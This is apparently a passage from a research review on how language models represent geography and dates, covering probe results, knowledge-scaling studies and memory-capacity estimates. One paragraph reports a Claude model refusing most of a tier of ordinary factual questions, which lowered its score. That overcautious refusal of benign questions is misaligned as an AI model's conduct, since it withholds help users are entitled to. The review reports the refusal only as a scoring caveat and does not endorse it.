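When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a country, its neighbours stayed in the training data. Barenholtz removed the neighbours too, by training probes on four continents and testing them on the fifth. He fixed the layer in advance, because choosing it with data from every continent would have let the held-out continent influence the result. The table gives the median error in degrees of latitude and longitude.

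| Continent left out | Pythia-2.8B (latitude / longitude) | Llama-2-7B (latitude / longitude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 17.5 / 25.8 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 18.9 / 142.3 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 9.0 / 63.2 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 39.7 / 26.0 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 45.4 / 181.0 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 5 / 13 | 3 / 8 |

The probes failed for both models. Over all the left-out places together, R² was −0.31 for latitude and −0.74 for longitude with Pythia, and −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2. A probe that always gave the average position of those places would have scored 0. Averaged word vectors and the Wikipedia entity vectors also had negative scores.

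Llama-2's lead over Pythia also mostly disappeared. Llama-2 was more accurate on both coordinates with a random split, but when a continent was left out of the probes' training data, each model had the lower median error in five of the ten comparisons. If Llama-2's advantage came from a better-ordered map, some of it should have remained more consistently.

But leaving a continent out of the training data is a harsh test, and even a model that represents positions well could fail it. Without the Americas, the training data contain hardly any places with strongly negative longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was trained on. In Oceania, both probes missed the latitude by 45 degrees or more, perhaps because Australian and New Zealand place names resemble those of British and American places, which are in the north.

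According to Karkada and colleagues, language models represent geography as curved sheets, and a linear probe that fits four continents can be far off on the fifth. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, make the same point about tests on unfamiliar data in general. A low score on such a test rules out a linear map, but the model may still store the variable faithfully on a curved surface.

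The same problem occurs with a much simpler quantity, the length of a word list. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a ridge probe that predicts this length from a language model's activations. After training on lists of 3 to 10 words, the probe predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 words and never got the length right. When trained on every length except one, it got the missing length right more than 70% of the time for lengths from 11 to 14. A linear probe could therefore read the longer lengths from the activations, but it could not learn to do so from short lists alone.

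Barenholtz's results for historical figures follow the same pattern. He divided the figures by year of death into five equal-sized blocks and held out one at a time. The three middle blocks have training data on both sides, while the first and last require the probe to extrapolate beyond the years it was trained on.

| Years of death left out | Pythia-2.8B, median error (years) | Llama-2-7B, median error (years) |
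| --- | --- | --- |
| 935 BC to 1150 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 328 | 337 |
| None (random split) | 139 | 101 |

On the three middle blocks, Llama-2's errors were close to its error on a random split, and it was more accurate than Pythia on all three. This agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that the gains for dates carry over to unseen blocks. But the middle blocks are a fairly easy test, because even averaged word vectors did about as well on them as on a random split. On the blocks at either end, both models failed badly and Llama-2's lead was small or absent.

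Wider activations may account for some of the improvement on unseen data. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, when the networks were narrow, probes on an untrained network with random weights generalised much worse to unfamiliar inputs than probes on a trained one. At large widths, probes on the untrained network did nearly as well. The simulated networks represented only two hidden variables, so the result may not apply to language models. But the 70B Llama-2 model is twice as wide as the 7B model, so better scores on a left-out decade do not guarantee a better internal timeline.

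### Order within countries

The remaining test compares places within the same country, which a country label cannot distinguish. The table gives Barenholtz's within-country and within-continent correlations for the places in his test set. The last column gives the within-country correlation for a new probe that he trained after removing the country labels from the activations.

| Input to the probe | Within continents (latitude / longitude) | Within countries | Within countries, labels removed |
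| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| True country only | 0.92 / 0.82 | none | not applicable |

The high correlations within continents are less impressive than they look, because predicting latitude from the true country alone gives a correlation of 0.92. Within countries, both models order places poorly. A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12% of the variation in latitude inside a country, and 0.20 to 4%. Within centuries, the correlations for year of death were only 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.10 for Pythia, and within decades they were close to zero.

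Differences between predictions within a country are so noisy that removing them improves the fit. Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for all places in the place's true country, and R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Averaging the predicted years of death within each true century raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94.

But the activations contain more order within countries than the ordinary probe extracts. To remove the country labels, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from each place's country to its activation and subtracted the map's prediction. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. A new probe fitted to the remainder ordered places within countries much better than the original probe, with correlations for Llama-2 of 0.55 and 0.53, up from 0.35 and 0.23.

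A correlation of 0.55 is consistent with an R² of 0.01. The correlation corresponds to about 30% of the variation within countries, which is only 4% of the total variation in latitude, and multiplying the two gives 0.012. The new probe improves on the original because the original minimises total squared error, which depends almost entirely on getting the country right. Its weights are fitted to do that, even where they scramble the positions of towns inside a country. After the removal, the only error left for the probe to reduce is within countries.

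This is the strongest evidence here that models hold something finer than country labels, since a single formula orders towns inside many countries. It doesn't prove that they hold a map, because a model might also have labels for Bavaria, Saxony and other regions, and a probe trained on German towns could give each of them the right latitude. The state or province attached to some names could supply these labels. A probe trained without any data from Germany would test this, but Barenholtz removed the state and province labels and left out regions in separate experiments.

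Some of the order within countries can also be recovered from word associations. When Barenholtz removed the part of the remaining activations that static word vectors could predict, Llama-2's correlations fell from 0.55 and 0.53 to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

Without the country labels, Llama-2's lead over Pythia within countries shrank from 0.15 to 0.08 for latitude and from 0.11 to 0.04 for longitude. Pythia's activations therefore contain nearly as much order within countries as Llama-2's, and about half or more of Llama-2's original lead probably came from cleaner sorting into countries. Llama-2's lead with the ordinary probe was not due to width, because it remained when Barenholtz compressed both models' activations to 300 numbers (0.29 against 0.18 for latitude).

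Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B differ in their training text and in their tokenizers, which split the same names into different pieces, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Barenholtz did not test the larger Llama-2 models, and he notes that they may hold more than coarse sorting. Gurnee and Tegmark compared sizes within one family, but they did not measure order within countries. For places, the evidence that size improves anything beyond the sorting is therefore thin. Results for the left-out countries and states barely improved, and the smaller gain in order within countries comes from comparing Llama-2-7B with Pythia-2.8B.

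## How many facts models of different sizes can state

Researchers can also measure what models have stored by asking them questions and counting the correct answers, without training a probe. Larger models answer more questions correctly. If that improvement is as large as the rise in probe scores, memorising more facts could explain the rise without any better internal map.

### Questions from easy to very obscure

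In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions. The "probes" are these questions, which models answer in words, rather than regressions on their activations. The questions are in seven tiers of 200, from facts that almost any model can state to facts that none of Li's reference models could. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but it could not reliably write hard ones because it can only ask about facts it has stored. Li took the hard ones from Wikidata and records of computer scientists' publications.

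A model's accuracy is its average score over the seven tiers. For 93 models with public sizes, from 135M to 1,600B, Li fitted a straight line against the logarithm of parameter count N, in billions:

accuracy = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + constant

Accuracy therefore rises by about 16 percentage points when the number of parameters increases tenfold, and by about 5 when it doubles. The line predicts accuracy from size across models with an R² of 0.91. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from its accuracy, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two.

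The gain from size depends heavily on how obscure the question is.

| Tier | Example | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 28 |
| 4 | Research field of Peter Druschel, a computer scientist | 30 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | 22 |
| 6 | Research field of Jeffrey Helt, a computer scientist | 8 |
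| 7 | Country of a mountain called Tadekho Hill | 2 |

Model size matters most in the middle tiers of difficulty, because small models already get the easy questions right and even very large models miss most of the hardest. This fits the flat result that Takagi and colleagues got for Llama 3.1 with mostly well-known people and places.

### How the choice of questions shapes the trend

Li sorted the questions into tiers with six reference models of increasing size: four Qwen models from 0.5B to 235B, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with about 1,000B parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that the larger model missed it because the question was ambiguous. This removed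 about 15% of the candidates.

The filter also removes genuine cases of a small model knowing something that a larger one does not, which builds a trend into the test. If all six models answered by tossing a coin, only seven of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers would never go from right to wrong as size increases, so the filter would remove 89% of the questions. Among the remaining questions, the smallest model would be right on one in seven and the largest on six in seven, although all six know equally little. Li's filter removed far fewer questions, so most of the trend existed before filtering.

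The slope, however, depends heavily on the design. If the tiers were equal and the sorting perfect, the 0.5B reference model would get one of the seven tiers right (14%) and Kimi K2.5 would get five (71%). That is about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, close to the fitted 16. A different set of reference models would have given a different slope. Li reports that R² stays at 0.907 when each model is left out of the fit in turn, but a reference model left out of the fit was still used to choose the questions.

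The 88 other models are better evidence, because they were not used in the sorting and still lie close to the line. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, also followed size closely (R² of 0.90), though Li had scores for only ten models.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found further problems in the first version of Li's paper. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers but never let a tier's score fall below zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised small models' scores, and removing the limit lowered R² from 0.92 to 0.82. Li called the first version premature and revised it, dropping the penalty and 89 flawed questions. The results above come from the revision.

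### How the gains compare with the probe scores

Li's trend mixes many model families, but the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed also have question-answering scores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, cite a world-knowledge benchmark on which Llama-2 scored 48.9% at 7B and 63.6% at 70B. This 15-point gain is close to what Li's line predicts. The share of wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 36.4%, a relative drop of 29%.

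If probe scores reflected only how many exact positions or dates a model has stored, a 29% fall in missing facts would produce a 29% fall in 1 − R². Between the same two models, 1 − R² for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes fell by 18% to 32% on the three sets of places and on historical figures. An increase in stored facts as large as the one measured by the benchmark could therefore explain roughly all of the gain on these four datasets.

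The falls were larger for headlines and for songs, films and books, at more than 40%. Memory might still explain the gain on songs, films and books if most of the titles are moderately obscure, the range where Li found that model size helps most. Headlines test inference as well as memory.

This comparison shows only that memory is large enough that it could explain the probe scores. The benchmark's questions are not about coordinates, and a model may store a town's country without its exact position. Since country labels alone can give a high R², a larger model could also raise the probe score considerably by storing very coarse facts.

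### Later models of the same size

If stored facts depend mainly on size, newer models should not recall more of them than older models of the same size. Li tested this by adding release date to the fit for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no improvement. If factual recall had improved as fast as general benchmarks do at a given size, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test on the first version with separate terms for each developer and each family, and without the reference models, and the result held every time.

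In Wu and Wei's fits, however, a Qwen3.5 model matches the probe score of an older Qwen2.5 model about nine times its size. If newer models do not store more facts per parameter, something else must have lowered the probe error, such as a clearer linear signal for truth. This evidence is indirect, because Wu and Wei's statements test whether a model recognises a fact, which is easier than producing it, and a general trend across 100 models may not hold for these two families.

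Question scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. For cautious models, the score is therefore a lower bound on what they have stored.

Mixture-of-experts models offer another check on the role of size. They contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its weights every time. Li found that total parameters predicted accuracy better than the parameters active for one token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC attribute part of the gap to the narrow range of active sizes, mostly between 10B and 40B, which by itself lowers R². The difference was much smaller in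 the first version's typical error in estimating a model's size, which was 1.69-fold from active parameters and 1.49-fold from the total. The total was still the better predictor, which fits the memory explanation because experts that are idle for one token can hold facts for another. Extra experts also add room for facts without lengthening the activation vector, so probing models that differ only in their number of experts would separate the effect of memory from that of width.

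### Recall of scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They did not choose the questions based on which models could answer them. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with published records. The quality score, from 0 to 1, is this accuracy multiplied by the reference's relevance to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the service, but the others checked it against human ratings and found 94.4% agreement. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper.

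Reference quality rose with the logarithm of parameter count across 16 dense models from 1B to 405B, with an R² of 0.79. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.08, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.64. Eight of the 1B model's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

Models of the same size scored very differently across families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B also beat the 27B Gemma 3 model (0.22) and the 32B Qwen3 model (0.29). Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Smith and colleagues attribute these differences to training procedure and choice of data. Probes for places showed the same kind of gap between Llama-2 and Pythia, so part of that gap may reflect how many facts each family has stored.

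Smith and colleagues then added the topic to the formula. They counted the works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. With P for the parameter count in billions and S for the number of works, the fitted law is

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They motivate the shape with superposition, the storing of more features than a vector has dimensions. The table shows what the formula predicts for a common topic and a rare one.

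| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria | 1,331 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Climate change, the common topic, gains more than the rare one between 8B and 70B. Its curve then begins to flatten, so the rare topic gains more between 70B and 405B. In this formula, making the model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600.

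The formula explains 60% of the variation across models and topics. Size alone explains 42%, and topic adds 18%. The count of works is a rough measure because in a topic with more works, the famous papers are mentioned more often but there are also more papers to remember.

Citation counts show more directly how models handle the long tail, the many facts that appear only rarely in training text. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model. Across ten dense models the median fell steadily with size, so the larger models recalled less well-known papers. If places work the same way, the extra towns a larger model knows are mostly obscure, as the memory explanation predicts.

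### How much room a model has for facts

Small models may lack the room to store more places and dates. Several researchers have estimated how many bits a model can store. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂(n) bits, so one bit is enough to choose between two.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. For example, each person had a random birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. They used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the least information its weights must contain. This was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes, provided each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it was about 1 bit per parameter.

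For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. This estimate is higher than the other one but compatible with it, because it counts any information about the strings, including strings that a model had only partly learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights, trained on top of the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher.

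These estimates can be used to calculate how much of a model's capacity Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets would fill. Storing a place's latitude and longitude to a hundredth of a degree, or about a kilometre, takes 30 bits. Twelve bits are enough to pick one year out of 3,000, or one day out of eleven years.

| Datasets | Entities | Bits per entity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sets of places | 89,420 | 30 | 2.7 million |
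| Three sets of dates | 97,249 | 12 | 1.2 million |

The places and dates in the datasets total just under 4 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model can hold 14 billion bits, so they would take up less than 0.03% of its capacity. Recognising the names would take more bits, but even ten times the total would be less than 0.3%. The smallest model that Gurnee and Tegmark probed, Pythia 160M, could hold 320 million bits, and the datasets would fill about 1% of that.

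Raw capacity therefore cannot be the only limit. Places and dates also compete for capacity with everything else in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7B model would still hold 350 million bits, about 90 times what the six datasets need. Pythia 160M would hold 8 million, only about twice what they need, so competition could matter for the smallest models.

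The same useless text reduced capacity 20-fold when each fact appeared 100 times, but only 1.3-fold when each fact appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the loss at 100 appearances from 20-fold to twofold.

### How often a fact has to appear

Whether a model can state a fact depends on how often that fact appears in its training text, which can differ greatly from how often the name appears. In Li's questions about places and institutions, models gave the names of prominent ones correctly 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. For obscure ones the two rates were close, at 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge but few give its opening year. A town's country or region probably accompanies its name much more often than a date does. Godey and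 colleagues found smaller probe errors for places in frequently mentioned countries.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, directly counted how often facts appeared and compared the counts with the geometry of the activations. They studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays, in OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J, an older 6B model. For the OLMo models, they searched the training batches, about 2 trillion tokens, and counted how often the two halves of each fact occurred in the same sequence. They also tested eight versions of the models saved during training.

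For each relation, they looked for one linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, that works for every subject. Here s is the activation of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", at a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model produces the answer, "trumpet". They estimated the matrix W and vector b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s change o and averaging the results. To test the formula, they used it to edit the activation of "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar", the instrument of a different musician. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeeded.

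This score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences. The average score exceeded 0.9, even early in training, above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. A larger model thus seems to need fewer repetitions before a relation becomes linear, so it would make more relations linear from the same text. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. They also did not set the frequencies themselves, so common relations may be more linear for some other reason.

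How accurately a model recalls a relation can differ from how linearly it stores it. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. For a country's typical food, the causality score at one point in training was 65% while accuracy was still 42%. In the final model, the two measures were within 11 points of each other on average.

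Larger models may therefore do better on rare facts both because they can recall more of them and because they can hold more of them in a form that a linear probe can read. The second reason involves better organisation, but only of a limited kind. For example, one of the relations links a landmark to its country, and a formula that works for every landmark supplies country labels without putting the countries in any order.

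## How stored facts could form a map or timeline

Writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, so the text that models learn from has an order that separate country labels lack. According to Karkada and colleagues, this regularity would lead even a model that learned only which words appear together to arrange its word vectors for places in a rough map.

### From shared mentions to a map

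Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear close together in a text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of the two words. The ratio y = Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) is 1 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and above 1 if they appear together more often. Karkada and colleagues convert the ratio into

Mᵢⱼ = 2(y − 1)/(y + 1)

Systems such as Word2Vec learn, to a good approximation, vectors whose dot products match these values. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.)

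As an invented example, three towns lie on a coast that runs north to south. Compared with chance, each town's name appears near itself three times as often, the names of neighbouring towns appear together equally often, and the names of the two end towns appear together a third as often. M is then 1, 0 and −1 respectively, and the vectors in the last column have exactly these dot products.

| Town | True latitude | M with North | M with Middle | M with South | Vector |
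| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 60 | 1 | 0 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| Middle | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| South | 40 | −1 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) |

The first number in each vector falls evenly from north to south, so a probe that computes 50 + 10 × (first number) gets all three latitudes right, although no sentence mentioned a latitude. The north-to-south order is already in these vectors, whereas with the separate labels for Norway, Egypt and Uganda it came from the probe's training data.

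The three vectors lie on a half circle, not a straight line, which affects tests on held-out places. A probe trained on North and South puts Middle at exactly 50. A ridge probe with a very small penalty, trained on North and Middle, puts South at 50 instead of 40, which is in the right direction but not far enough. Barenholtz's probes for historical figures similarly did well on the middle periods and badly on the first and last.

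Karkada and colleagues call the general condition translation symmetry. It holds if the rate at which two words appear together depends only on the distance between the times or places they name. For evenly spaced words, they proved that each principal component of the vectors is then a wave. Months form a circle, years form an open curve with ripples, and places form a curved sheet. In English Wikipedia, the link between two months or two years does weaken roughly exponentially with the time between them. In that case the size of the wave with frequency k is

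a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ is the distance over which the link fades. Slow waves are therefore the largest. With σ = 1, the wave that repeats once a year has almost four times the variance of the one that repeats twice a year. This explains why the first few components of the activations already give a rough position.

For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that states farther apart are mentioned together less often, and calculated the components that would result. They found similar patterns in word vectors, in a text-embedding model with 308 million parameters and in Google's 2B Gemma 2 model. They compared the patterns by eye and left out Gemma's strongest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

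The map also doesn't depend on sentences that name two places together. When Karkada and colleagues set how often each pair of months appears together to the chance level, vectors of 1,000 numbers still put the months in a circle, because other words also vary with the season. For example, "ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography. If so, a model could give an obscure town a rough position from the few words that surround its name, and storing facts about the town would also place it on the map.

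### What size adds

This theory predicts a map even in tiny models, and Godey and colleagues did find recognisable continents in the smallest ones they tested. Size would add precision, since each further component is a faster wave that carries finer detail. If a probe uses the r strongest components, its squared error, as a share of the total variation, falls as

r^(−1/D)

where D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. This error is the same quantity as 1 − R². Doubling the number of components halves it for a timeline and cuts it by 29% for a map. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the rate for word vectors of the years 1900 to 2020, measuring the error on the years used to fit the probe.

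The 70B Llama-2 model is twice as wide as the 7B model. If its number of useful components also doubled, 1 − R² should fall by 29% for places and 50% for dates. The measured value fell by 18% to 32% for places and 23% to 46% for dates, so the prediction fits places well and dates less well.

However, another of Barenholtz's results counts against this explanation. If the number of components were the limit, compressing Llama-2 7B's 4,096 numbers to 300 should have more than tripled 1 − R² for latitude, but it rose only from 0.12 to 0.14 as R² fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The smaller model seems to have had enough components, and its errors probably came from missing facts or noise.

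Extra width can make a map harder to see. Among the word vectors for US states, the shorter ones showed the geography more faithfully than the longer ones, which also pick up weaker and noisier patterns. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports something similar for autoencoders, small networks that squeeze their input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The months formed a circle when the network had fewer than six numbers, but not when it had 12 and could rebuild the input almost perfectly.

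### Overlapping directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how small networks store more features than their vectors have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. That is about 0.016 for Llama-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, and 0.011 for the 70B model, which has a width of 8,192.

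A probe that reads latitude along one direction also picks up a little of every other feature present, and picks up less of each in a wider model. The variance of this noise is proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width. If the noise caused all the error on world places, doubling the width would halve 1 − R² from 0.119 to 0.0595, raising R² from 0.881 to about 0.94 without any new facts or a better map. The measured R² at 70B was 0.911. A larger model also stores more features, and each one adds noise, so the calculation probably overstates the benefit of extra width.

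Smith and colleagues used the same idea to explain why models recall some facts and not others. In their account, a model recalls a fact if its signal exceeds the noise:

f^β > 1/√N

Here f is how often the fact appears in training text, β determines how quickly repetition strengthens the signal, and N is the number of dimensions available for facts. They also assume that the kth most frequent fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.23), using an exponent they measured on a catalogue of research topics. The number of facts above the threshold then grows as N^(1/(2.46β)).

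With β = 1 and N equal to the width, the 70B model would recall about a third more facts than the 7B model. Llama-2's score on the world-knowledge benchmark was 30% higher at 70B than at 7B. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured β and another value would give a different prediction. Smith and colleagues say that they can test only the combined effect of the power laws with their data, not each law separately, and that the superposition account motivates their formula but does not prove it. They also expect that the relation between size and N will not hold in very small models.

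Some overlap between vectors is only random noise, but some is useful. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from lack of space, from structural interference, which reflects real relations in the data. A map is an example of structural interference, since the vectors of neighbouring towns overlap because the towns appear in similar contexts, and a probe benefits from that overlap.

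Facts can also become linearly readable without any map. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations such as birthplace or occupation. Because the facts were random, the model could not infer one from another. It still learned to store each subject as a sum of vectors, one per relation, and a linear formula fitted to some subjects recovered the answers almost perfectly for others.

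The model recalled everything once its vectors had 128 numbers. When the researchers froze the subjects' vectors at random values, the model needed at least 512 to recall 16 relations. They also proved that the width needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from 4,096 subjects to nearly 17 million would about double it. This is another reason to doubt that lack of width keeps small models from storing more places.

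Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same structure in pretrained models of 1B, 8B and 14B parameters. They tested each model on facts it had already learned, meaning that the right answer was among its top three predictions. A linear probe ranked the right answer first for 53% to 55% of these facts at all three sizes, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The models come from two families, and the answers are words instead of coordinates, but the result suggests that larger models score higher on such probes mainly because they have memorised more facts.

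### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model has a mesh of reference points and represents a place as a weighted sum of the nearest points at each scale. The representation of a village in Ohio might combine points for the Midwest, Ohio and the nearest city. A probe would give each point its own latitude and add up the results. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more points and finer scales, and to place each entity among the points more accurately. They presented all this as a guess to inform later work.

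Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, examined the geometry more closely in Llama-2 7B. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method searches for the functions of the year, or of map position, that a linear formula can predict best. Modell used 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the mainland United States from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, and kept half of each for testing.

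The most predictable function for dates was almost the year itself. Three functions for places were much more predictable than the rest, and the best had a higher R² than latitude or longitude. Modell then rotated the functions to make each one as concentrated as possible. Five functions of time separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on test items. Many of the 32 functions of place each picked out a single US state.

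These results fit a mesh with points for states and decades, but they also fit the theory of waves. Adding waves of different frequencies can produce a bump in one place, so the same activations can look like broad waves or local points, depending on the rotation. Modell's rotation is designed to favour local points. Modell tested only the 7B model, so the prediction that larger models have more points is untested. Repeating the analysis on the 13B and 70B models and counting the functions that a probe can predict would test it.

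The mesh would also explain why, for US places, the ordinary proximity error fell between 7B and 70B while the error for held-out states barely changed. If the larger model has a finer mesh, with extra reference points inside Ohio, a probe trained on Ohio towns learns where those points are. A probe trained without Ohio gives them almost no weight, as with the missing "Norway" label, so its predictions depend on the coarser points that both models have. A longer list of regional labels would produce the same result, and at this scale there may be little difference between such a list and a finer mesh.

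### Models trained on a known world

With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly what the training text contained about each place. Several groups have avoided this problem by training models on data from worlds they built themselves.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 points over a square of 100 by 100 km. They continued training the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model on sentences that gave the distance and bearing from one point to another, without giving any coordinates. They then tested the model on pairs it had not seen, and trained a small neural network to read each point's coordinates from the model's activations.

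| Pairs in the training text | Error in distance for unseen pairs | Probe's average miss (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | not reported | 39.2 |
| 40% | 2.63% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 0.85% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0.11% | 1.2 |

The probe was not linear, which weakens the comparison with the other results. But it failed on the untrained model, so it could not have produced the map by itself, and distances between activations also matched distances on the ground. Even a 0.5B model can build an accurate map if its training text describes one thoroughly. Storing 40% of the 523,776 pairs of points would take about 210,000 entries, while storing the map takes only 2,048 coordinates.

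Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied a case without this saving. They used a network shaped like a hub station with many separate railway lines of equal length. The model learns only which stations are next to each other. It could store these links in a lookup table, with an arbitrary vector for each station, which is called associative memory. In geometric memory, the vectors reflect how far apart the stations are.

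The models learned the geometric kind. After training on links alone, the vectors for the first and last stations of a line were more alike than those of stations on different lines, although the two never appeared together in the training data. In a harder test, the model was given the last station of a line and had to name the first one after the hub. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it on this task for 75% of the lines and tested it on the others. Accuracy was as high as 100% in networks of up to 50,000 stations. With a lookup table, the model would have had to chain together as many as ten links internally, which is very hard to learn.

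Noroozizadeh and colleagues then ruled out the obvious explanations for the geometry. The same models could memorise small station networks with the stations' vectors frozen at random values, so they had room for a lookup table. A table takes up no more than about twice the space of the geometric version. It is also quicker to learn, and in one small network it formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. Very simple two-layer neural networks, which can't hold a lookup table, formed cleaner geometry than transformers did. The researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, and they leave open why the geometric kind dominates.

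If language models learn places in the same way, memorising facts and organising them could together explain higher probe scores. A model that memorises which places are linked may build a map as a result, and a larger model that memorises more links would have more to build it from. The experiments do not show that larger models organise the same links better. The geometry did not come from a shortage of room, so extra room should neither destroy it nor be necessary for it.

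Training time also matters, because the lookup table formed first. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found similar stages in a model trained on random walks through Manhattan's streets. The model learned to represent legal moves and the direction of its goal before its precise location. The paper found a highly faithful street map in the model, whereas earlier researchers had concluded from taxi-ride models that such training produced nothing close to the real one.

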